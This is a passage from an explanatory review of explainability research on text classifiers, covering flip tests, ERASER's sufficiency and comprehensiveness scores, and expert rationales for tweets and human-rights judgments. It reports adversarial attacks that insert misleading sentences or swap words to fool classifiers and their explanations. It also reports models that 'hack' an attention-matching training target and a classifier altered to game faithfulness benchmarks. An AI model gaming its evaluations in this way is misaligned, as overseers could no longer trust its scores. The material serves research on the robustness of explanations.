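| that | 9.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Average | 9.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Even these small rates matter, because experts labelled only 6.7% of the tweets in the dataset aggressive. A few extra false alarms per hundred tweets would make up a large part of a classifier's warnings. Zhong and colleagues add that a deployed system might label millions of tweets, and that they tested only a few of the words that could change a prediction.

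The two LSTMs again give the cleanest comparison. The one trained on marked words flipped its predictions less often than the other for all 18 inserted words, and its average flip rate over the six main words was 39% lower. Among all five classifiers, it had the lowest rate for only three of the six main words ("a", "on" and "into") and three of the twelve in the appendix. The earlier network had a lower rate than this LSTM for six of the 18 words, including "da", "that" and "basically".

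The 2016 support vector machine ranked a marked word first more often than the earlier network did, but inserting the six main words flipped its predictions more than three times as often. Adding "basically" changed its label on 206 of the 800 tweets, or 26%. The rationale rank leaves out harmless tweets, where most flips happen. A classifier can therefore give a curse word the most influence whenever a tweet contains one and still let "basically" decide the label of a tweet that doesn't. The choice of words may have been somewhat unfair to the support vector machine, because the candidates came from a logistic regression, and those two methods are more alike than either is to a neural network.

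The logistic regression weights were a poor guide to what the networks had learned. "Basically" had a weight of 1.67, about twice that of "on", but inserting it flipped the earlier network's prediction on only 0.5% of tweets, compared with 4.5% for "on". "Of" had a weight of 0.07 and flipped the prediction on 2.4%. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding misleading cues in text classifiers, first searches the data for features spuriously correlated with a label, then tests which of them the model relies on, since a trained model may use only some. A feature is spuriously correlated with a label if the label is more or less common when the feature is present than it is overall.

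### Did the altered tweets still look real?

If an inserted word makes a tweet unreadable, a changed label is weak evidence of how the classifier would treat real tweets. Zhong and colleagues mixed 18 altered tweets with 18 real ones and asked their experts to identify which were altered and rate how natural each one was. The experts knew how the altered tweets had been made.

| Rating | Altered tweets | Real tweets |
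|---|---|---|
| Natural | 7 | 14 |
| Reasonable but awkward | 8 | 1 |
| Nonsensical | 3 | 3 |

The experts sorted 25 of the 36 correctly. Guessing would get 25 or more right less than 2% of the time, though Zhong and colleagues describe the result as only slightly better than guessing. The experts could often see the difference, mostly because the altered tweets were awkward. They found only a few of the altered tweets nonsensical, and just as many of the real ones.

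The awkwardness of the altered tweets may have caused some of the flips, but it is less likely to explain the differences between classifiers, which all received the same tweets. The experts did not judge whether an insertion changed a tweet's meaning. Zhong and colleagues assumed that function words such as "of" could not make a harmless tweet aggressive, which is reasonable for most of the words they tested.

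### What the flip rate leaves out

A flip is direct evidence of a classifier's behaviour, and the test needs no marked words. But it can only find problems with the words researchers choose to insert. The logistic regression gave "Saturday" a weight of 4.6, slightly more than "glock", a make of pistol, and gave "buses" 4.4. Neither was among the 18 inserted words, so a classifier could have learned to treat either as a threat without any effect on its flip rates. An attribution method scores every word in a tweet, so it can reveal words that nobody suspected, as it did with "a" and "on".

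Zhong and colleagues also counted only flips from "not aggressive" to "aggressive". Flips the other way could hide a threat from an outreach worker. Tweets that a classifier already labelled aggressive stayed in the 800 even though they could not flip in the direction counted, which slightly favours classifiers that label many tweets aggressive. A classifier that labelled every tweet aggressive, or none, would have a flip rate of zero.

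The flip rate also depends on how close a prediction was to the threshold. Suppose a classifier labels a tweet aggressive when its confidence exceeds 0.50. If inserting "on" raises the confidence from 0.49 to 0.51, the label flips. If it raises another classifier's confidence from 0.05 to 0.45, the label stays the same, even though the change is twenty times as large. A model with few borderline predictions can have a low flip rate and still be very sensitive to the inserted word. Reporting the average change in confidence alongside the flips would show this sensitivity.

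### Removing words until the label changes

Researchers also use flips to test attribution methods. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, studied networks that classify reviews and questions. They removed items in order of attention, highest first, until the label changed, rescaling the remaining attention weights to add up to 1 after each removal. They repeated this with items in random order and in an order based on gradients. If flipping a label takes ten removals in attention order but only three in another order, the attention ranking has put less important items near the top.

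For ten of the 16 networks that processed words in context, removing items in gradient order flipped the label with fewer removals than attention order in more than half of the test documents. Attention order often needed fewer removals than random order, so attention carried some information about importance. These results only compare the rankings with each other, because finding the smallest set of items that flips a label would require trying an exponential number of combinations.

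Removing one item usually left the predicted label unchanged. One type of network assigned attention to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document. Removing the sentence with the most attention left the label unchanged in at least 84% of the documents in each of the four datasets. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because documents contain repeated information, which is also a problem when deleting single words. An unchanged label is therefore weak evidence that the removed sentence had no influence.

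Neither this erasure test nor Zhong and colleagues' test compares the model's reasons with an expert's, and a flipped label means something different in each. If removing a few top words changes the label, the attribution method has found words the model relies on, whether or not they are good reasons. A label that changes when "on" is added shows a fault in the model.

### Inserting a misleading sentence

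In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) combined insertion with a comparison against human rationales. They tested rationale models, in which a selector picks words or sentences from the text and a predictor chooses a label using only that selection. Such a model could ignore a misleading sentence by not selecting it.

Their strongest attack uses a sentence that resembles the real evidence but has no bearing on the answer. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the article about Lopez. To a positive review of a beer's appearance, they added "The tea looks horrible." They measured three things:

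- **Loss in accuracy:** accuracy on the original texts minus accuracy on the altered ones.
- **Loss in agreement:** F1 with the human rationale before the insertion minus F1 after it.
- **Attack capture rate:** the share of the inserted text that the model selects as part of its rationale, which should be 0.

On the beer reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.5% for an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text, but only from 95.4% to 89.7% for one of the rationale models. On reviews of hotel cleanliness, the accuracy of the same type of rationale model fell from 94.5% to 51.3%, a larger drop than the ordinary classifier's. Another rationale model trained on the hotel reviews selected the adjective in sentences such as "My car is dirty" 98.5% of the time. It had learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described.

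Unlike the flip rate, the capture rate helps researchers tell whether a label changed because the selector took the inserted sentence for evidence or because the predictor misread a good selection. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, used the same measures but divided each loss by the original score, so that a drop from 80 to 60 counts as 25%. On questions about short passages, one of their models selected the inserted sentence 93% of the time, but its answer F1 fell by only 4.9%. Its predictor had apparently learned to cope with bad selections, so the model would have looked robust on accuracy alone.

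### Changing the explanation while the label stays the same

A model's explanation can also change while its predicted label stays the same. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searched for such cases by replacing words. They masked each word in turn to find those that most affected the explanation. Starting with these, they tried up to 15 similar words of the same part of speech for each and kept the replacement that changed the explanation most without changing the label.

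In one news report, replacing "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", "location" with "places" and "Romania" with "Rumania" left the classifier's label as world news and lowered its confidence only from 0.99 to 0.97. However, the word scores from integrated gradients before and after the changes were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). An expert who marked the same words in both versions could therefore agree well with the model on one and badly on the other. But swapping one politician for another also changes the meaning, and the classifier may have used different words afterwards, in which case the change in scores would be correct.

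This doubt applies less to rationale models, because the predictor receives only the selected text. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) inserted short strings of unrelated words, chosen to change the selection but not the label. For one model of beer reviews, the selection shifted towards commas, full stops and other meaningless text in 57% of the affected examples. The predictor still gave the right label, so it could evidently do so from text that no reader would accept as a reason. Training the models to keep their labels under attack did not make their rationales much more stable.

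Rankings change especially easily when several words have similar scores. If the top word in a tweet has an influence of 0.22 and the next has 0.21, a tiny change can swap them and move the rationale rank from 0 to 1. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) therefore measure stability by how many of the top features stay at the top, instead of by the total change in scores. In one of their image examples, the explanation with the smaller total change kept only 36% of its top 50 pixels, while one with a larger total change kept 92%. As a defence, they train the model to widen the gap between the top features and the rest, and to make its gradients change more slowly as the input changes.

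### Does training on human rationales make a classifier more robust?

The lower flip rates of Zhong and colleagues' LSTM suggest that it does, but the researchers did not test whether the experts' choice of words was responsible. Perhaps any constraint on the attention weights would have helped. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* with two transformers, BERT and DeBERTa. They trained some copies to attend to the words people had marked, and others to attend to the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding marked ones where possible. They trained a third group with no attention target and a fourth to spread attention evenly.

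Herrewijnen and colleagues trained the models on film reviews, hate speech and statements for or against a topic, and tested them on similar texts and on texts from other sources. Guiding attention often improved accuracy, especially with only 100 or 200 training examples. But guiding it to random words often helped as much as guiding it to human rationales. They suspected that the extra target acts as noise and keeps the model from memorising its training data. To check, they shuffled the labels so that there was nothing real to learn. The unguided models began to memorise the examples after about 70 to 100 training steps, while both kinds of guided model resisted memorising them.

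Human rationales did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, so that the sentences in positive reviews ended in exclamation marks and those in negative reviews in question marks. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the cue reversed. A model that relied on punctuation would get nearly all of the reversed reviews wrong. With the cue in 75% of the training reviews, the F1 scores for the labels were:

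| Attention training | Unmodified reviews | Reversed cue |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT, random words | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| BERT, human rationales | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa, human rationales | 0.94 | 0.37 |

Human rationales made a large difference to BERT's results on ordinary reviews. Training with random words, which never included exclamation or question marks, also drew attention away from the cue, but BERT needed to learn where the useful evidence was. With the cue reversed, BERT still got almost everything wrong. It used the content of a review when the punctuation gave no clear signal, but followed the punctuation when the two conflicted. DeBERTa was less affected by the cue but also failed on most of the reversed reviews. These scores are averages of three training runs and depend on how the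 training penalises misplaced attention. With one of the other penalties, random words did as well as human rationales or slightly better in several comparisons.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports a similar result. When the training data contained strong misleading features, models trained on the given reasons were the most accurate on clean test data in all three datasets. Together, these results suggest that human rationales help most when the data contains misleading features that a model could learn instead of the real evidence. The gang-related tweets are probably such a case, because they contain an accidental link between "on" and aggression.

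Earlier experiments with inserted sentences were less encouraging. Chen, He and colleagues found that training the selector on human rationales raised its agreement with people but also made it more likely to select the misleading sentence. When that sentence came at the start of an article, a selector trained without human rationales picked it 56% of the time, and one trained with them picked it 88% of the time. Training on rationales also increased the loss in accuracy, averaged over sentences placed at the start and at the end, from 5.2 to 8.8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that supervised models lost more of their agreement with human rationales under attack.

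Chen, He and colleagues suggest that such selectors overfit to the human rationales. A selector may learn to pick sentences that share words with the claim, because people mark such sentences, and a misleading sentence built from the claim shares many of its words. The human rationales contain no examples of sentences that look relevant but that a person would reject. When Chen, He and colleagues added random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalised the model for selecting them, the supervised model's loss in accuracy fell from 8.8 to 3.9 points. Yeo and colleagues had some success with a different kind of supervision, a second model that checks whether each sentence supports or contradicts the claim. Their selector picked the misleading sentence 32% of the time, compared with 55% for one trained directly on human rationales.

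### Agreement after training for agreement

Once training rewards a model for agreeing with experts, that agreement is no longer independent evidence about the model, as the pictures of clothing showed. Training changes whatever raises the score most easily, which may be the attribution rather than the evidence the model uses to make its prediction.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, showed how this happens in text. They trained a transformer on short film reviews and rewarded it when the attention in its top layer matched human rationales. They scored the match as the chance that a word marked in the rationale outranks an unmarked one, where 50% is random. The score for top-layer attention rose from 35.6% to 78.6%. They then applied five other attribution methods to the same model. The scores for four of these changed by 0.3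 percentage points or less, and the score for the fifth rose from 59.0% to 64.5%.

Words can influence a transformer's prediction in the layers below the top one, so the model could move its top-layer attention to the marked words and still use other words in those layers. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the training target. The guided model classified texts from other sources slightly better, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly, but there was little sign that it relied more on the marked words.

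They did make the model depend more on the words people mark by rewarding a measure that combines attention across all layers and requiring a very close match. Agreement then rose for all six attribution methods, but the model became a worse classifier, with the F1 for the labels falling from 94.4 to 91.1 on reviews like those in the training data and by one to three points on texts from other sources.

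The same concern applies to the LSTM trained on marked words, although tests that mask or insert words are harder to pass by moving attention alone. The drop in flips on all 18 words is good evidence that the LSTM's behaviour changed. But the test is not fully independent of the training. The experts had instructions not to mark words such as "on" and "basically", so training discouraged attention to the kind of word that Zhong and colleagues later inserted. Words such as "Saturday" and "buses", which the instructions did not exclude, would be a harder test.

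## The ERASER benchmark: testing human rationales on models

Masking or inserting a single word can show whether a model relies on it. Researchers can test a whole rationale the same way, even one a person marked. They give the model only the marked words, or everything except them, and check how its confidence changes. ERASER, short for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning, made these tests standard. DeYoung and colleagues built the benchmark because earlier studies had used different datasets and measures, which made their results hard to compare.

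### Seven datasets, one annotated by specialists

ERASER puts seven existing datasets into a common format:

| Dataset | Task | Average length in words and punctuation marks | Agreement between people (token F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
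| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 0.80 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a passage is right | 303 | 0.75 |
| CoS-E | Answer a common-sense question | 28 | 0.65 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 16 | 0.80 |

Evidence Inference is the only ERASER dataset with rationales from specialists. DeYoung and colleagues hired four medical professionals to mark all the evidence in 125 articles, which took about half an hour per article. Each article had only one annotator, because the researchers expected people with so much expertise to agree. As a result, Evidence Inference is also the only dataset without a human baseline. For the other datasets, the extra annotations came from crowd workers, hired English speakers and members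 of the research team. That is reasonable for film reviews, which need no special training to understand, but most ERASER scores therefore measure agreement with careful readers rather than experts.

ERASER reports agreement with human rationales separately from faithfulness, and it has no overall score. In the first results, attention agreed with the human rationales better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, as measured by AUPRC. But on all seven, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than deleting those that attention ranked highest. An average of the two scores would have hidden this difference.

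Agreement with human rationales also varied independently of accuracy. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects words and predicts the label from those words alone. When trained on human rationales, the model had a label F1 of 0.719 on FEVER and a token F1 of 0.234 against the human rationales. Without that training, the scores were 0.718 and zero.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

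Sufficiency measures how far a model keeps its prediction when it sees only the rationale. Comprehensiveness measures how far its confidence falls when the rationale is missing. Suppose a classifier labels a film review as positive, and someone has marked the words that justify the label:

| Input | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 |
| Marked words only | 0.80 |
| Review without the marked words | 0.70 |
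| Empty text | 0.50 |

ERASER calculates both scores as drops from the confidence on the full text:

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

On this scale, a good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. For attribution methods that rank all the words, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results.

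These drops are hard to interpret without the last row of the table. If the classifier's confidence on an empty text were 0.80, the marked words would add nothing, yet the sufficiency drop would still be a modest 0.10. Carton, Rathore and Tan, in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, therefore divide each drop by the drop for an empty text, here 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. They also reverse the direction of sufficiency, so that higher is better for both scores:

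normalised sufficiency = 1 − 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.75

normalised comprehensiveness = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

The marked words alone preserve three quarters of the confidence that the full review adds, and removing them takes away half of that added confidence. Carton and colleagues count any rise in confidence as a drop of zero and keep both scores between 0 and 1.

Normalising matters most when a model has a default label. One dataset consists of Wikipedia comments, some of which contain personal attacks. For a harmless comment, the correct human rationale is empty, because there is nothing to mark. The model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so these rationales looked almost perfectly sufficient. Normalising removed most of that apparent success. Researchers still use the normalised scores, for example in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of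 human rights judgments.

### How human rationales performed

Carton and colleagues applied these tests to human rationales from six datasets. Four came from ERASER (Movie Reviews, FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI). The others were the Wikipedia comments and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review extracts. The team trained four types of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT.

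Human rationales often did poorly. Removing them lowered the confidence of RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. In five of the six datasets, they were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest. This may partly reflect how little the simpler models' confidence changed, since removing the human rationales hardly affected it either.

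Individual examples show several causes. One claim was that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The marked evidence included the date but not the album's title, and without the title the model lost nearly all its confidence. In a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one. That attack was enough for the model to reach the right label, but removing it had almost no effect because the other attack remained.

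In a third example, the annotation was sound. One sentence described a man who "sits" on a couch and the other a man "laying" on it. The annotator marked these two words, which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. The model's confidence fell sharply when it saw only them, apparently because it had not learned that they conflict. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the gap is in the annotation or in what the model has learned.

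Scores also changed during training. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after about one pass through the data, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness sometimes kept fluctuating, so the same human rationales could score differently on two equally accurate copies of a model.

### Confidence, accuracy and redundancy

A model can become less confident without becoming less accurate. Human rationales had an unnormalised sufficiency of 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC, where 1 means no loss of confidence. When RoBERTa was given only the rationales instead of the full text, it made more mistakes on e-SNLI but fewer on MultiRC. Removing the rest of a passage can remove distracting text as well as evidence.

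Carton and colleagues also trained models on the rationales alone, so that the training data included short fragments like those used in testing. This improved accuracy on rationale-only texts in four of the six datasets, and in three of those four the model did better than one trained and tested on full texts. The improvement was clearest on e-SNLI, but part of it may come from the rules about which sentence annotators could mark, which make the position of the marks a clue to the label.

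Researchers tested human rationales for redundancy by removing random words from them and tracking sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose an annotator marked "dull" and "tedious" in a review. If "tedious" is dropped from the rationale, "dull" still supports the label, so sufficiency hardly changes. But comprehensiveness falls quickly, because "tedious" now supports the label from the remaining text. When the answer instead depends on two sentences together, dropping one from the rationale greatly reduces sufficiency but has little effect on comprehensiveness, because the dropped sentence is of little use by itself.

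| Property of the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated evidence | falls slowly | falls fast |
| Words that depend on each other | falls fast | falls slowly |
| Irrelevant words | falls slowly | falls slowly |
| Only essential words | falls fast | falls fast |

The rationales for film reviews and personal attacks contained a lot of repeated evidence. The rationales for e-SNLI and MultiRC, where the model must combine pieces of text, depended more on all the marked words being present.

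Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales are not automatically a gold standard. A model whose rationales matched the human ones perfectly could still score poorly on faithfulness if the human ones were incomplete.

Kamp and colleagues later tested the sufficiency of human rationales with four small transformers, including the more recent ModernBERT. The models were generally more accurate on texts where their confidence fell most when only the rationale remained. The researchers had expected the opposite, that texts with highly sufficient rationales would be the easiest to classify. They conclude that sufficiency mainly reflects the influence of the surrounding words, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

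Part of this result probably follows from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues measured confidence in the correct label. When a model misclassifies the full text, that confidence is already low and can't fall much further, so texts with large drops will mostly be ones the model classified correctly. Their results still show how much the score depends on the model. ModernBERT was on average more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, while BERT was less confident.

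### Optimising the scores directly

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on the model and on how an explanation ranks the words, so anyone who can run the model can search for the ranking that scores best. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this with beam search, which builds the ranking from the top, one word at a time, and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

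On film-review sentences of about 19 words, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency drop of 0.020. LIME, the best of the five existing methods tested, did worse on both scores, at 0.682 and 0.033, and took slightly longer. If these scores really measure the quality of an explanation, there seems to be little reason to use LIME.

Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search was producing rankings that exploit the formula without describing the model any better. This is the usual objection, based on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The rankings did well on most other deletion tests and remained competitive after Zhou and Shah added random noise to the order.

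They also tested whether the search could find a known reason. They gave film reviews random labels and planted clues to those labels, so an accurate model had to rely on the clues. When the clue was a single inserted word, both the search and LIME found it every time. In a harder version, the clue was a pattern of small changes throughout the text, such as using "a" for one label and "the" for the other. The clue accounted for 60% of the search's top-ranked words, compared with 63% for LIME and 65% for SHAP. Optimising the scores did no obvious harm, but despite its large lead in comprehensiveness, the search was no better than the other methods at finding the planted clues.

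A search cannot optimise directly for planted clues because it has no access to the answer. Experts' marks have the same advantage, as long as nobody has used them to train the model or the explanation method.

Changing the model is a more serious way to raise the scores. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, made a classifier respond differently to texts with missing words than to complete ones. On film reviews, this raised attention's comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words then scored better than LIME had with the original classifier. High scores are therefore weak evidence when a model's developer had a reason to optimise them.

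### Texts with missing words

Hsia and colleagues' result was possible because a text with missing words is easy to recognise. Such texts also make the score hard to interpret when nobody is trying to manipulate it. A model trained on complete reviews has rarely seen a list such as "great, moving, superb", or a review with gaps where the adjectives should be. If its confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar form of the text. Hase, Xie and Bansal discuss this problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). Normalising doesn't solve it, since an empty text is even less like the training data.

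*ICE* (2026), a study of faithfulness tests for language models, compared deleting words to replacing them with other text, and the results differed by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English tests that used deletion, the explanations did worse than randomly chosen words.

One remedy is to retrain the model on texts with the important words removed, much as Carton and colleagues retrained on rationale-only texts. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the retrained model is not the one in use. It may also learn to rely on evidence that the original ignored, which would make the removed words seem less important than they were.

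Hase and colleagues suggest including randomly masked texts in the original training, so that the model is used to gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this into its definition of faithfulness, under which a test that masks words is valid only if the model's training covered such texts.

This is rarely possible with a model that someone else trained. Another option is to replace the evidence while keeping the text natural, for example by changing "a moving film" to "a tedious film". *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared this with deleting or masking words, using a version of Google's Gemma model trained to follow instructions. Texts with deleted or masked words often fell outside the model's normal range of inputs, while the rewritten ones stayed within it. However, a rewrite also adds new evidence,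 so if "tedious" changes the label, that doesn't show how much the model had relied on "moving".

### Keeping the annotators' disagreement

The tests described so far use a single set of words as the human rationale, even when several people marked different words. In May 2026, Muscato and colleagues examined the effect of preserving these differences, using the English posts of HateXplain and the Brazilian comments mentioned earlier.

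The annotators were not domain experts in the way a radiologist or medical coder is. The Brazilian comments come from *HateBR*, a collection by Vargas, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), who describe its annotators as specialists, and Muscato and colleagues also use the word "experts". But whether a comment is offensive depends partly on a reader's background and values, so two annotators can mark different words without either being wrong.

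Muscato and colleagues call a rationale hard if it comes from a majority vote, and soft if it uses the graded weights described earlier. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each label. Hard scores such as token F1 need a fixed set of words, while soft scores work with graded values. To compute soft comprehensiveness, they weaken each word in proportion to its weight instead of deleting it.

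One English post about immigration shows the difference. Two annotators called it hate speech, while the third called it offensive and also marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". A classifier trained on majority votes labelled the post as hate speech and selected the six words that at least two annotators had marked. A second classifier, trained on soft labels and rationales, labelled it offensive and selected all nine words that anyone had marked. Measured against the majority's words, the first classifier's token F1 is 1.0 and the second's is 0.8, and these scores are reversed when measured against all the marked words.

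The benefit of keeping annotators' disagreement was uneven across the full datasets. The table compares classifiers trained to focus attention on the marked words. Soft accuracy compares the predicted probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label.

| Dataset and training | Token F1 | AUPRC | Accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, majority votes | 0.651 | 0.753 | 69.6% | 0.644 |
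| English, soft labels and rationales | 0.681 | 0.798 | 68.4% | 0.694 |
| Brazilian, majority votes | 0.745 | 0.831 | 90.4% | 0.877 |
| Brazilian, soft labels and rationales | 0.655 | 0.814 | 90.9% | 0.876 |

On the English posts, soft training improved agreement with the human rationales and brought predictions closer to the spread of opinion, though accuracy against the majority label fell slightly. On the Brazilian comments, training on majority votes produced better agreement with the rationales. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer training generally gives better hard and soft scores, but these Brazilian results are an exception. Annotators agreed more often on these comments, which left less disagreement to preserve. Each classifier used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

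The choice of score can reverse a comparison. Another training method trains a model to predict hidden parts of the human rationales, then trains it on the labels. On the English posts, counting every word that any annotator had marked, instead of only those a majority had marked, raised this model's F1 for matched spans from 0.141 to 0.495 but lowered its AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.239. Across all the English classifiers, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.01. Human disagreement does not explain all of the difference between them, because AUPRC is calculated from a ranking of the words without a cutoff and could differ from a hard score even if every annotator had marked the same words.

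Faithfulness rankings could also reverse between the hard and soft versions of a metric. On the Brazilian comments, the classifier trained on majority votes had higher hard comprehensiveness than one of the classifiers with soft training (0.454 versus 0.142) but lower soft comprehensiveness (0.430 versus 0.554). The choice of version therefore changed which classifier appeared to rely more on its rationale.

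Kamp and colleagues found some support for keeping words that only one annotator marked. On HateXplain, all four of their models kept more of their confidence when they were given every word that any annotator had marked than when they were given only the words that all annotators had marked. The larger set leaves out less of the text, so some advantage was likely anyway. But training on the larger set also improved classification in most of their comparisons, which suggests that the disputed words contained useful evidence.

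Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate a classifier's rationales for 40 English posts, and the raters often disagreed. When they rated how much sense the selected words made for a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, their scores ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. The raters also judged whether the words reflected what had influenced the classifier, but Jacovi and Goldberg reject this kind of human judgment as a test of faithfulness.

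## Human rights judgments: comparing models with lawyers

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Applicants allege breaches of particular articles, such as Article 6 (the right to a fair trial) or Article 8 (the right to respect for private and family life). A judgment sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs, followed by the law and the outcome. Researchers train classifiers to predict from the facts whether the court found a violation.

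Predicting a case's outcome is of little use to a lawyer when the court has already decided it. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) argue in *From Dissonance to Insights* that a classifier could be most valuable for showing which facts contributed to the outcome, for example to help lawyers search earlier cases. That only works if the classifier relies on legally relevant facts. It might not, partly because the wording of the facts section may contain hints of the outcome that a classifier could learn to recognise. The court's registry finalises that section after hearing from both sides, and registrars decide what to include and how to frame it.

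### Paragraphs marked by one lawyer

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) treated whole paragraphs as rationales. Its dataset contains about 11,000 cases, and a legal expert marked the important paragraphs in 50 of them. The classifier had to predict which articles the applicant had alleged. This is easier than predicting what the court decided, since a custody dispute, for example, suggests Article 8 whoever wins.

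The researchers trained their model to select paragraphs as well as to predict the articles. A sparsity penalty discourages long selections, a continuity penalty scattered ones, and a comprehensiveness penalty ones that leave out useful evidence. Some of these penalties did not help, and others needed changes because one case can involve several articles. Chalkidis and colleagues added a constraint called singularity, which requires the selected paragraphs to support the prediction better than other selections would. It improved the rationales, even compared with training the model on noisy examples of good rationales. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the agreement between the models and the expert as fairly limited.

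With only one expert, there was no human baseline. Comparing whole paragraphs can also overstate agreement. The cases that Xu and colleagues studied average about 40 paragraphs of about 70 words each. If a lawyer chose a paragraph because an authority ignored a complaint, and the model responded to the name of a court in the same paragraph, the comparison would count this as a match.

### How often two specialists agreed

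Xu and colleagues therefore asked two specialists in human rights law, both co-authors of the study, to mark individual words. One had worked at the court as a case lawyer, and the other was a visiting professor of law who had been a trainee there. They used ten cases to develop shared guidelines, then marked another 40 separately. Many applicants allege breaches of several articles, so the 40 cases gave 76 case-article pairs. The specialists marked the relevant words for each pair.

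The specialists knew which articles the applicant said had been violated, but not the court's decision. They predicted the outcome and marked the words that supported their prediction. Xu and colleagues chose this procedure because experts who have to justify an outcome they disagree with may mark different words.

The specialists' Cohen's kappa averaged only 0.24 across the 76 pairs, ranging from −0.03 to 0.56, and exceeded 0.4 for just 13 of them. On average, the former case lawyer marked 485 words for each pair and the professor marked 373, in cases averaging 2,764 words. With selections of that size, a kappa of 0.24 means they shared roughly 150 words, while two random selections would share about 65. This estimate ignores that Xu and colleagues left very common words, such as "the", out of their calculation.

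### Why the specialists disagreed

Together with the specialists, Xu and colleagues listed possible causes of disagreement, including ambiguous law, confusing narratives, missing information and personal views. They then looked for measurable signs of each cause and compared the specialists' average kappa with and without them:

| Feature of the pair | Average kappa with the feature | Average kappa without it |
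|---|---|---|
| Allegation missing from the court's database | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Article 6 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Judges did not vote unanimously | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Court listed the case as a key case | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The largest difference concerns missing information. The court's database mainly records an applicant's main allegations and often omits subsidiary ones. Xu and colleagues restored the missing allegations by hand but did not tell the specialists which allegations were subsidiary. The specialists said this distinction strongly affected how they read a case.

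Article 6 caused a similar problem. It covers many complaints, from unreasonable delays to biased judges, and the specialists knew only that the applicant had invoked the article. One could have been looking for signs of delay while the other looked for bias. More detailed instructions might have prevented some of this disagreement, so lawyers may be capable of higher agreement than 0.24.

Agreement was also lower for cases with longer fact sections (a correlation of −0.27 with the number of paragraphs). The specialists agreed more on cases where the judges had disagreed, contrary to what Xu and colleagues expected. They suggest that the law in those cases had since become settled. Whether the specialists were equally familiar with a case made no clear difference to their agreement.

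Xu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of when the specialists agreed more on which words to mark. They report that agreement was higher between specialists who predicted different outcomes (0.34 against 0.23), perhaps because they picked the same facts but weighed them differently. But in their description of the method, the higher figure is for pairs with the same prediction. If that is correct, the result shows only that people who reach the same conclusion tend to mark similar words.

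All these comparisons are correlations, and several pairs often come from the same case, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The difference for missing allegations is probably too large to be due to chance.

### Accurate models with the same low agreement

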